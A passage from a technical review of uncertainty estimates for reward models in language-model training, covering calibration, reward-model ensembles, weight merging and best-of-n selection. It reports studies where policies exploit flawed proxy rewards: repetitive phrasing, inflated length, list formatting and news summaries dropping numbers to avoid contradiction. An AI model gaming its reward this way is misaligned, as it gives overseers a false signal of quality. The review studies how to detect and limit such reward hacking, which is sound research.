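*RewardUQ* did not train any policies, because the team wanted to keep the quality of the estimates separate from the many other influences on reinforcement learning. Its results therefore do not show which method makes the best penalty. A low average calibration error also does not establish that the error bars are largest where the errors are largest. In the closest earlier test, by Gleave and Irving in 2022, an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, as Afrin and Shihab report.

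Developers can often reduce the average gap between a reward model's confidence and its accuracy with little extra work. *WildReward* (2026) uses Platt scaling, which multiplies the score margin by one fitted number, adds another and applies the sigmoid function. With the two numbers fitted on half of an RM-Bench test set, the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half was 2.76%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trained a model to predict probabilities for quality grades and reports an ECE of 5.18% on RewardBench, compared with 26.72% for an untrained 32-billion-parameter scorer.

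Training labels can also harm calibration. Hahami and colleagues point out that a pair with a preference probability of 0.51 gets the same hard label as one with 0.99. They recommend keeping the probabilities where an AI judge can supply them and training with the Brier score.

### Calibration after the policy changes

Calibration is measured as an average over a particular set of answers, so a reward model that is calibrated on held-out answers may not be calibrated on the answers an optimised policy produces. Suppose a reward model predicts a 90% chance of success for each of a large group of held-out answers. Of these, 98% are ordinary and succeed 91% of the time, and 2% are strange and succeed 41% of the time. Overall, 90% succeed, so calibration looks perfect. If the trained policy writes strange answers half the time, only 66% of its answers succeed, but the reward model still predicts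 90%.

Overoptimised policies produce strange answers. Yang and colleagues give an example that repeats phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". Their proxy reward model scored it 7.1, while the gold reward model scored it −0.9. Held-out pairs of ordinary answers contain few such examples. A statistical guarantee does not help if it assumes that new answers resemble the calibration data, as Pan and colleagues' does. They acknowledge that severe distribution shift during policy training may make their intervals less reliable.

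A Laplace variance can be too small for an unusual answer. It is large only if the answer's features or gradients point in a direction that the training data constrained weakly. If the network maps the unusual answer to features similar to those in the training data, the variance stays small.

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration during reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on maths problems for 100 steps and checked all 25,600 of its answers against the answer key. Their judge, a 27-billion-parameter model with a special output head, estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Before training, they had fitted its two Platt parameters on answers from four other models. The judge's expected calibration error during training was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a token-probability judge built on the same model. Throughout training, its average reward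 was 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy.

On harder problems, the judge made the opposite error and was overconfident. In a run on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed, it gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct, and the ECE rose to 0.11. It still ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 89% of the time. The parameters had been fitted on a set with many more correct answers and did not suit this one.

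This is encouraging evidence for moderate shifts, though the researchers tested their own company's judge, and 100 steps is a short run. The judge also predicts correctness, which can be checked against an answer key, while a reward model for clarity or tone has no such key.

Process reward models score partial solutions by their chance of leading to a correct answer. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) found that these models often overestimate that chance. The paper's correction improved calibration on both a standard maths test and harder, unfamiliar competition problems, but only for reward models that already ranked partial solutions reliably.

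*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) identifies a further source of error. The chance of finishing a solution correctly depends on which policy continues it. If $\hat r$ is the predicted chance, $q_1$ the true chance under the policy that produced the training data and $q_2$ the true chance under another policy, then

$$\hat r - q_2 = (\hat r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2).$$

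More training data can reduce the first term but not the second, because the quantity being predicted has changed. When a weak policy continued the solutions, predictions were too high on familiar problems and even less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

None of these three studies tests whether the spread of an ensemble or a Laplace variance matches the reward error on an optimised policy's answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor's results suggest that recalibration needs few labels. Refitting their two parameters with 100 labelled answers from the new subject lowered the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090 for code and from 0.088 to 0.075 for graduate-level science questions. They propose the same remedy for hard problems. During reinforcement learning, the labelled answers would have to come from the current policy, and they would become less representative as training continued.

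## Experiments that used one uncertainty estimate at several stages

Calibration tests cannot show whether using an uncertainty estimate improves the policy. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first study of whether ensembles protect language models from overoptimisation. They used the same ensemble for best-of-n sampling and PPO, and measured the results with a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had done.

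### Five reward models and a gold model

The gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. It produced the training labels by comparing two answers to each of 46,000 prompts. In some experiments Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of these labels to simulate disagreement between annotators. They then trained five proxy reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. The main results come from proxies with 44 million parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion.

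The team combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are pessimistic.

In best-of-n sampling, $n$ went up to 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4. At that $n$, all three rules gave higher gold scores than the average of the five proxies used individually. The gain was about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score still peaked and then fell under the mean, but it did not fall under the two pessimistic rules.

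These percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale. A rise from 1.0 to 1.3 is a 30% gain, but if every score were one point higher, the same rise would be a 15% gain. The 75% figure also reflects how badly the single proxies did with noisy labels.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, one policy trained against a single proxy named the right one and then repeated several times that it was a major hub.

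With noisy labels, PPO training on the mean of the ensemble's five scores raised the variance between them about 2.5 times, while training with the variance penalty raised it by only about 20%. This suggests that pessimism helped because it largely stopped the policy from moving towards answers that some of the proxies overrated, as the policy trained on the mean had done.

### Averaging or pessimism

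The plain mean of the same ensemble is a fairer baseline for the pessimistic rules. The team's win rates allow that comparison and don't depend on where the gold scale's zero is set. Each win rate is the share of prompts on which the ensemble's answer got a higher gold score than a single proxy's answer, so an ensemble that was only as good as the single proxy would win 50%. The figures below are for noisy labels.

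| Rule | Best-of-n, 7M proxies | Best-of-n, 44M | Best-of-n, 1.3B | PPO, 7M | PPO, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57.7% | 57.8% | 72.3% | 50.8% | 56.2% |
| Mean minus variance penalty | 61.3% | 58.2% | 73.8% | 59.0% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, averaging accounts for most of the gain. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, the penalty adds only 0.4 points, even though overoptimisation was visible when the mean was used alone. In PPO, the penalty adds 8.2 points with the smallest proxies and 6.9 with the largest, more than averaging does. The PPO win rates vary by about 3 points depending on which single proxy is the opponent, so these differences are fairly large but imprecise.

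Pessimism plausibly matters more in PPO than in best-of-n sampling, because PPO can train the policy to produce answers that the original model would almost never produce, while best-of-n only chooses among answers sampled from the original model.

The flipped labels make this a favourable test for ensembles. Random flips are unrelated to an answer's content, so they give the five proxies no common reason to overrate a particular kind of answer. Human annotators, however, often overrate the same kinds of answer. If most of them prefer longer answers, every reward model trained on their labels is likely to learn that preference.

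### Ensembles with different pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained their reward models on human judgements instead. They also varied the pretraining of the underlying language model, which Coste and colleagues had kept fixed.

The team pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The team then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without adding false claims. For the news task, the reward models learned from labels on single examples, not from preferences.

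The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data but often chose different answers. The 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40% if they did not.

Models with the same pretraining also missed some of each other's errors. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice an average of 2.21 points higher than a random summary. Models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed scored the choice 1.96 points higher than a random summary, and models with different pretraining scored it 1.68 points higher. A developer who checked the choice only against models with the same pretraining would therefore have found a gap of 0.25 points, less than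 half of the 0.53-point gap found by models with different pretraining.

The likely reason is similar to the weakness of head ensembles. Models that start from the same representation of text may all miss a distinction that the representation lacks. Different pretraining at least gives the five models different starting representations.

Models with more varied errors also disagree more. If each of $J$ models has error variance $\sigma^2$ and no offset of its own, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, Afrin and Shihab show that the average variance of the scores around their mean is

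$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

Suppose five models each have an error variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.6 between their errors. The mean score then has an error variance of 0.68, by the same formula as for repeated verdicts from one judge, and the average disagreement is 0.32. If giving the models different pretraining cuts the correlation to 0.3, the error variance of the mean falls to 0.44 and disagreement rises to 0.56. The second ensemble is more accurate even though its members disagree more, so comparing the spread of two ensembles is a poor way to decide which one to trust.

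The table compares ensembles of five reward models with a single reward model, all with 3 billion parameters. The best-of-n columns give win rates against the starting policy, and the reinforcement-learning columns give average scores with a KL penalty of 0.01. A larger T5 reward model was the evaluator in every case.

| Reward | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant, best of 32 | Reddit summaries, RL | Assistant, RL |
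|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% | 1.73 | 2.25 |
| Same pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% | 2.36 | 2.56 |
| Same pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% | 2.17 | 2.48 |
| Different pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% | 2.37 | 2.65 |
| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% | 2.40 | 2.69 |

Averaging the reward models' scores gives better results than using a single model in every column. Averaging models with different pretraining improves the results further, although the difference is negligible for Reddit summaries under reinforcement learning. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average lowers the result in six of eight comparisons and raises it only slightly in the other two.

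This result for pessimism is much weaker than the PPO result in the 2023 gold-model experiments. The choice of penalty could explain part of the difference, since Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted exactly one standard deviation, while Coste and colleagues used a variance penalty and tuned its strength. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models were also larger and probably made fewer errors of the kind that differ between seeds. The penalty did help a little in best-of-64 sampling with the smallest models, where such errors should be more common. It raised the win rate for Reddit summaries from 72.1% to 73.1% when the reward models in the ensemble had different pretraining.

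Ensembles also did not stop overoptimisation, though using members with different pretraining prevented most of the damage. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, the team loosened the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025. The evaluator's score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single model, from 1.50 to 0.04 for the mean of an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and from 1.75 to 1.22 for the mean of an ensemble whose members had different pretraining.

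The evaluator may understate the problem because it was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. The team therefore also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model with no access to those data, to judge the policies trained with the largest reward models. These judgements showed more cases in which further optimisation made the policy worse.

### The errors that all five models shared

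Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the trained policies had changed drastically and found five that ensembles did not prevent, even with different pretraining:

- On the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%. In the preference data it was about 8%, for both preferred and rejected answers.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length. Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
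- Reddit summaries also copied much longer passages from the original post.
- News summaries became very short.
- News summaries left out numbers, which made them harder to contradict but less informative.

The changes in the Reddit summaries suggest how these errors arise. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, which was probably reasonable within the range of lengths they saw. All five reward models learned this preference and applied it to lengths well outside that range. Their scores agreed at those lengths, so the ensemble's spread did not reveal the error.

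No formula for combining the scores can correct an error that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by taking any set of scores, adding a quantity $h$ to the true quality of each answer, and subtracting $h$ from every reward model's error, which leaves the scores unchanged. For example, five reward models might all give lists an extra point because lists are better, or because all five overrate them. The scores are the same in both cases, so developers need outside evidence, such as new human judgements of long lists.

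*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) is more optimistic and derives a rate at which the average of several reward models converges. It assumes the models are independent draws from one distribution of approximations to the true reward, such as separate training runs. Averaging doesn't remove an error that the runs share, so if they overrate answers formatted as lists by one point on average, the mean of a thousand runs will still be about one point too high.

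Using models from different developers does not necessarily solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on school-level maths problems with a reward averaged over four evaluators: the model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Each evaluator's score was its log-probability of answering "yes" to a question about the solution. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy rose at first. With longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, which shows that the trained model could still exploit an average over quite different models. The experiment tested only the mean, so a penalty for disagreement might have delayed the fall.

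### One reward model that predicts its own spread

Lou and colleagues' reward model predicts the mean and variance of each answer's ratings. They tested it in best-of-n sampling, iterative DPO and PPO, and used GPT-4 to judge the resulting answers. The model had 8 billion parameters, far more than the proxy reward models in the 2023 gold-model experiments.

In best-of-n sampling, the reward model chose among answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the win rate against a set of reference answers rose with $n$. The description of this experiment mentions only ranking by reward, so the result is evidence that the scores were good but not that the variance was useful.

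The DPO experiment did use the variance to select training pairs. In each round, the policy wrote several answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the reward model ranked them to produce pairs of chosen and rejected answers. A policy trained on all the pairs did much worse than one trained with the standard reward model for that starting policy, but a policy trained on only the less uncertain half did better than the standard one.

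Both runs used the same reward model, so a better average score cannot explain the difference, but the amount of data might. According to the team, training on all the pairs was harmful because many of the answers were unlike those the reward model was trained on. Training on any half of the pairs could have done less harm because it involved fewer bad ones. The team does not report a run on a randomly chosen half, which would have tested this.

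In PPO, the team penalised answers whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Without the penalty, the trained policy beat the starting policy in 60.2% of comparisons. The win rate was higher with each threshold the team tried (10, 30 and 50), and highest with 50. The lower thresholds penalised more answers and left less useful signal to learn from. This is the team's best evidence for the value of using uncertainty, because the runs with and without the penalty used the same reward model and training prompts.

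It is less clear what the penalty was acting on. The predicted variance should mainly reflect how much people's ratings differ. To show that it also rises on unfamiliar answers, the team gave the reward model multiplication problems with random numbers, and the variance was larger there. However, all three sample answers the team prints, including 713 × 4104 = 2,926,152, are correct. A penalty based on this variance would lower the reward for answers to unfamiliar questions, whether right or wrong.

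### Merged reward models as a control

Weight averaging tests whether ensembles helped mainly because later stages used their disagreement. It merges the models and discards that disagreement, so most of the benefit should disappear if this explanation is correct.

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained language model and averaged their weights. The runs differed in learning rate, dropout and data order, and some started from different checkpoints of the instruction-tuned model.

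On summarisation, a policy trained with the merged model beat a policy trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, according to a separate preference model. Merging more models, up to ten, raised the peak quality and delayed the later decline. Quality still declined eventually, as it did with the mean in the other experiments. Merging therefore seems to provide much of the benefit of an ensemble without using any uncertainty estimate to train the policy.

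However, WARM averages the models' weights, which is not quite the same as averaging their scores. When some training labels are wrong, each run memorises them differently. Ramé and colleagues found that averaging weights removes much of this memorisation, while averaging scores preserves it. Part of WARM's advantage over a single model may therefore come from a reward less affected by wrong labels, which an ordinary ensemble would not provide.

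In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) compared a newer kind of merged model with pessimistic ensembles. They began with a language model of 1.1 billion parameters and copied some of its layers into eight "experts". One expert processed every token, and a router chose which of the other seven to use for each. After training the model on preferences, they merged the experts into a single ordinary reward model. Each ensemble contained four reward models trained with different seeds.

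A policy was trained against each reward using PPO with a KL penalty of 0.01. GPT-4.1 nano then compared the policies' answers. The table gives results for the best merged model, which used six of the seven optional experts at a time during training.

| Rule used by the rival ensemble | Merged model wins | Ties | Merged model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Lowest score | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
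| Mean minus variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

The merged model outperformed all three ensembles, including the two that used disagreement. It scored answers about as fast as a single reward model, while the ensemble took four times as long. A merged version that used four experts at a time lost to the mean, by 11.8% to 17.1%, but beat both pessimistic rules. The plain mean was therefore the strongest ensemble against both merged models. This suggests, indirectly, that pessimism did not help the ensembles here, contrary to the 2023 PPO results with noisy labels.

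This comparison provides limited evidence. Most of the verdicts were ties, the models were small, and the gold score for the merged models still fell after its peak. In a separate accuracy test, the ordinary reward model chose the preferred answer on one dataset only 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing. Fu and Xue also changed how the reward model learns, so their gains do not come from merging alone.

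Averaging reward models' weights may be hard to combine with training them to predict uncertainty. When Lou and colleagues averaged the weights of two reward models, the RewardBench score rose for models that predicted only a rating but fell for models trained by maximum likelihood to predict a spread as well. A developer who wants a merged model that takes little compute and gives a usable variance cannot assume that merging will preserve either the ranking of responses or the variance estimates.

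### Separate tests and a full chain

Each of these experiments used uncertainty at one stage at a time. Coste and colleagues started best-of-n sampling and PPO from the same fine-tuned model, and did not use the answers selected by best-of-n sampling in the PPO experiment. Lou and colleagues likewise ran DPO and PPO separately. In a full chain, both the policy from one stage and the uncertainty would carry over to the next.

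A brief search has so far found no study that uses one uncertainty estimate at successive stages of the same pipeline. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, describes Lou and colleagues' use of variance as a penalty within reinforcement learning, which is a single stage.

The iterative DPO experiment comes closest to using one uncertainty estimate at several stages. It trained a policy over several rounds and removed uncertain preference pairs in each one, but it used the uncertainty only to filter pairs. The team also did not compare filtering in every round with filtering in just one, so the experiment does not show whether the benefits accumulate.

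Gains measured in separate tests of each stage may not add up when the stages are combined. Suppose a pipeline fine-tunes on selected answers and then runs PPO. If pessimistic selection removes most of the repetitive answers, a penalty in PPO may add little. The combined gain could also exceed the sum of the separate gains, because optimising twice against the same faulty reward makes its errors more harmful, and protecting only one stage might achieve very little.

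An experiment could measure this by running the pipeline four times. Let $G_{ab}$ be the final quality, with $a = 1$ if selection uses uncertainty and $b = 1$ if PPO does. A stage that does not use uncertainty uses the mean score of the same ensemble. The interaction between the stages is

$$I = G_{11} - G_{10} - G_{01} + G_{00}.$$

As a hypothetical example, if the win rate is 60% when both stages use the mean, 63% with pessimistic selection alone, 64% with pessimistic PPO alone and 65% with both, then $I$ is −2 points. The separate gains of 3 and 4 points add up to 7, but using both methods together gains only 5.

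These four runs would still not test passing uncertainty between stages, because each stage could calculate its own penalty from scratch. A fifth run would have to store all five scores with every selected answer, along with how strongly the first stage had optimised against them. PPO could then adjust its penalty to account for that optimisation. The most important comparison is between this run and the one that uses uncertainty independently at both stages. If they produce equally good policies, developers can recalculate uncertainty at each stage instead of passing it on.

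All five runs should use the same set of reward models, preferably ones that were pretrained differently from each other, and the same amount of computation. If a stage discards uncertain examples, another run should discard the same number at random. People, or an evaluator that did not learn from the same preferences, should judge the final results. Afrin and Shihab recommend two measures of quality whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. Repeating the runs with new human labels collected between the stages would also be useful. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles help as much when developers keep retraining the reward models on fresh judgements, which could correct errors that all the models in an ensemble share and that the ensemble cannot detect by itself.

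## Uncertainty in best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest stage for testing an uncertainty estimate, because the policy stays fixed and different selection rules can be compared on the same answers. In experiments by Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al., averaging the scores of a reward-model ensemble produced most of the gain at this stage, and penalizing disagreement among its members added little. Later work mostly uses a single reward model and focuses on either how strongly to select by its scores or which scores to distrust.

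### Why the winning score is too high

Smith and Winkler showed that picking the highest of several unbiased scores introduces an upward bias, because overrated answers are picked more often than underrated ones. *Valuing Winners* (2026) studies the same bias in randomised experiments and derives it from the convexity of the maximum, which makes the expected maximum of several estimates at least as large as the maximum of their expected values.

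When answers differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. For normally distributed quality and noise, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement as

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_n,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. The last factor is about 1.77 for 16 answers and 3.04 for 512, and it grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log n}$. If quality and noise both have variance 1, the winning score is too high by about 1.25 with 16 answers and 2.15 with 512. Independent noise like this slows the rise in true quality without reversing it, as Gao and colleagues had pointed out.

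For true quality to fall, the errors have to be concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose a reward model ranks 99% of a policy's answers perfectly, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 0.99, but gives the top 1% of its scores to worthless answers. It would still order about 98% of random pairs correctly. The expected quality of the winner is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,0.99^{\,n+1}.$$

| Answers sampled | 1 | 10 | 100 | 512 |
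|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality of the winner | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

The chance that none of the sampled answers is worthless is 90% with 10 answers and below 1% with 512.

### How hard to select

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the point beyond which the true reward declines the hacking threshold. They replace each proxy score with its rank $u$ among the policy's answers, from 0 to 1, and treat the true reward as a function $r_t(u)$ of that rank. The highest of $n$ ranks has density $n u^{n-1}$. Setting the derivative of the expected true reward to zero gives the condition for the threshold:

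$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

For the reward model with the worthless top 1%, the solution is $n \approx 9.5$.

Their main theorem states that as selection gets stronger, the expected true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. It assumes that the true reward is bounded and non-negative, and that stronger selection consistently moves probability towards higher ranks, as best-of-n does. The expected true reward can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. Reward hacking is only the last of these four outcomes, although the theorem's title refers to its "inevitability".

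These assumptions do not guarantee the conclusion. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its rank is between 0.5 and 0.7 or above 0.99, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is 0.21 with one sample, 0.26 with two, 0.12 with ten and 0.63 with a hundred, so it rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the rank rises. That is plausible when a reward model is reliable except on the highest-ranked answers, but a developer who sees quality fall as n grows cannot be certain that it would keep falling.

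Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the threshold numerically. It needs proxy scores and true rewards for a sample of answers. A developer might get the true rewards from a stronger judge that takes too much compute to run on every answer. HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks answer $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$ instead of always taking the top-scoring one. At $\lambda = 0$ every answer is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

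In a synthetic test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, the team reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward for only the top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more samples, the tuned soft rule achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. The team also trained 44-million-parameter proxies on labels from a gold model. Where these proxies led to overoptimisation, the tuned soft rule reached the peak true reward and avoided the later decline.

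HedgeTune measures how far the reward model can be trusted on average and applies one selection strength to every prompt. It needs no uncertainty estimate for individual answers, but if the reward model is reliable on cooking and poor on law, that strength will be too weak for cooking questions and too strong for legal ones.

### A variance penalty from 2024

Yang and colleagues tested whether penalising each score by its variance would improve best-of-n selection. They trained a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model on comparisons labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model, estimated the variance $\Lambda$ of each proxy score $r$ with Laplace-LoRA, and selected the answer with the highest $r - k\Lambda$. They also tried subtracting $k\sqrt{\Lambda}$.

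The policy, with 1.4 billion parameters, wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The team used this one pool to calculate results for every smaller $n$. If $N$ answers are sorted from the lowest score to the highest, the $i$-th answer is the best of a random subset of $n$ with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

For small $n$, this averages over many subsets. At $n = 12{,}500$ there is only one subset, so each prompt contributes a single answer. The results are therefore noisiest at the largest $n$, where overoptimisation is usually worst.

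With the unpenalised proxy, the gold score began to fall at high $n$, and adding the penalty improved it considerably. The penalty also lowered the proxy score of the selected answers more as $n$ grew, as expected if heavier selection finds more doubtful answers. The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance penalty may have done slightly better at low $n$.

The plain mean of an ensemble also did much better than a single proxy, and subtracting the Laplace penalty from that mean improved the results further. Because both versions used the same mean, the further improvement is fairly direct evidence that the variance was useful, although the proxies were tiny and the gold model's labels contained no disagreement between annotators.

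### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A Laplace variance can fail to flag a strange answer if the reward model's features for that answer resemble those of familiar ones. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead train a second network to learn the reward model's internal features for ordinary answers.

They take the features $T(x,y)$ that the frozen reward model computes at its tenth layer. A smaller network $P$ learns to predict these features from the same prompt and answer. Its training data are the policy's own answers to up to 5,000 training problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and it needs no labels of right and wrong. The prediction error should be small for answers like those in training and larger for unusual ones. The pessimistic score is

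$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2.$$

The method reverses an older reinforcement-learning technique that gives an agent a bonus for reaching states that a predictor gets wrong, because these states are probably new.

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the main reward model was an OpenAssistant (OASST) model based on DeBERTa, a small text encoder. The team sampled up to 512 answers per problem on GSM8K, on the harder competition problems of MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K. The table gives accuracy at the best $n$ and then at $n = 512$.

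| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

At $n = 512$, adding the penalty to the reward raised accuracy by 9.6 points on GSM8K and 9.3 points on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the combination scored 3.3 points higher than the reward model alone did at its best $n$, so a developer could not have matched it just by sampling fewer answers.

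But the penalty alone accounts for most of the gain on GSM8K, and on the other two benchmarks the reward model made the results worse. In tests of different penalty strengths, $\lambda = 0$ means the reward alone and $\lambda = 1$ the penalty alone, so the best value, 0.8, appears to weight the penalty four times as heavily as the reward. The paper gives the strength used in the main experiment as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. The main GSM8K result of 81.1% is close to the 81.0% obtained at 0.8 and well above the 72.5% obtained at 0.2.

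### Uncertain or merely unusual

On BIG-Bench Hard, selecting answers by the uncertainty penalty alone reached 22.1% accuracy, which is better than picking at random. With only one answer per problem, every rule makes the same choice, so the accuracy of a random answer can't be much above 17.3%, the reward model's best result at any $n$. This is surprising because a measure of reward uncertainty should not be able to pick good answers by itself. A reward model can give a terrible answer a low score with little uncertainty, and a rule that chose the least uncertain answer could then select it.

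Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's failure on problems much harder than its training data. They argue that its scores on such problems depend mostly on superficial signs of quality, while the penalty favors answers with familiar patterns. This seems right but incomplete. The familiar patterns came from GSM8K, so favoring them can't reflect knowledge of how to solve logic puzzles or track shuffled objects.

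The answer format probably explains part of the result. The GSM8K prompt required the policy to put its final number after four hash marks. In one example, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer without the marks from first to 996th among 1,000 answers ranked by reward. In another, a short, correct answer with the marks rose from 976th to first. The team notes that on easier problems most answers contain the right result but not all follow the format, and that the penalty filters out those that don't.

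The 1.7% score on BIG-Bench Hard suggests the same. Many of the benchmark's questions are yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so guessing would score far higher. The reward model was probably selecting answers that never gave a final choice in a form the grader could read. If so, a penalty that favours answers with a clear ending would raise the score a great deal, whether or not it reflects the error in the reward.

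The team's other experiments show that the penalty depends on the reward model's features but is not a calibrated error bar. When the predictor learned the outputs of a random network instead of those features, accuracy at $n = 512$ never exceeded 74.9%. A larger predictor matched the reward model's features more closely, with a loss of 0.127 compared with about 0.25 for the smaller predictors, but its accuracy was lower, at 78.4% to 80.2% compared with 81.3% to 82.2%. The team attributes this to the larger network also predicting the features of strange answers well. The penalty therefore varies with the predictor's capacity, which has no effect on the uncertainty in the reward.

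Yu and colleagues also analyze a simplified linear model in which the true reward depends on a few familiar features. The reward model scores these correctly but also responds to unfamiliar features that have no effect on quality. They prove that the gap to the best available answer grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log n}$ with ordinary best-of-n but stays below a fixed limit with a suitable penalty. The result assumes that unfamiliar features never improve an answer, which would be false for an original proof or an unusually clear explanation. The true reward in the linear model also keeps rising with $n$ even without the penalty, so the linear model does not reproduce the fall seen on GSM8K.

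A better test would first remove all answers in the wrong format, then compare the penalty with simple measures of typicality, such as how many other answers reach the same result. If the penalty measures reward uncertainty, it should still be larger where the reward model's errors are larger, including for answers the reward model underrates.

### Limiting the whole distribution

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, protect against scoring errors without trying to locate them. They use $\varepsilon^2$ for the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers. Best-of-n can make any answer up to $n$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so a rare error can become common. One term in the bound on the resulting loss is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$. For the reward model whose top 1% of answers are worthless,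 $\varepsilon^2 \approx 0.01$, so $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$ reaches 1, the entire range of the reward, at $n = 100$.

Their algorithm samples from

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the best policy under a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which punishes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than the KL divergence does. The algorithm draws $n$ answers, uses their scores to estimate $\lambda(x)$, and then goes through the answers in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one it accepts. Once $n$ is large enough, drawing more answers makes the sampling more exact but does not strengthen the selection. Only $\beta$ controls that.

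In the example with the worthless top 1%, suppose the proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.02$. Then $\lambda$ is 0.8, and no answer becomes more than 10 times as likely as before. The worthless answers together get a probability of just under 10%, and the expected quality is 0.84 however large $n$ becomes. With best-of-n, expected quality peaks at 0.81 and falls to 0.01 at $n = 512$. A penalty that correctly identified the worthless answers would bring the quality close to 0.99, but it would give no protection if it failed to identify them.

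Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm with four reward models. The table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy relative to a random answer from the policy, Phi-3-Mini. The margins of error are about one point.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | Limited shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
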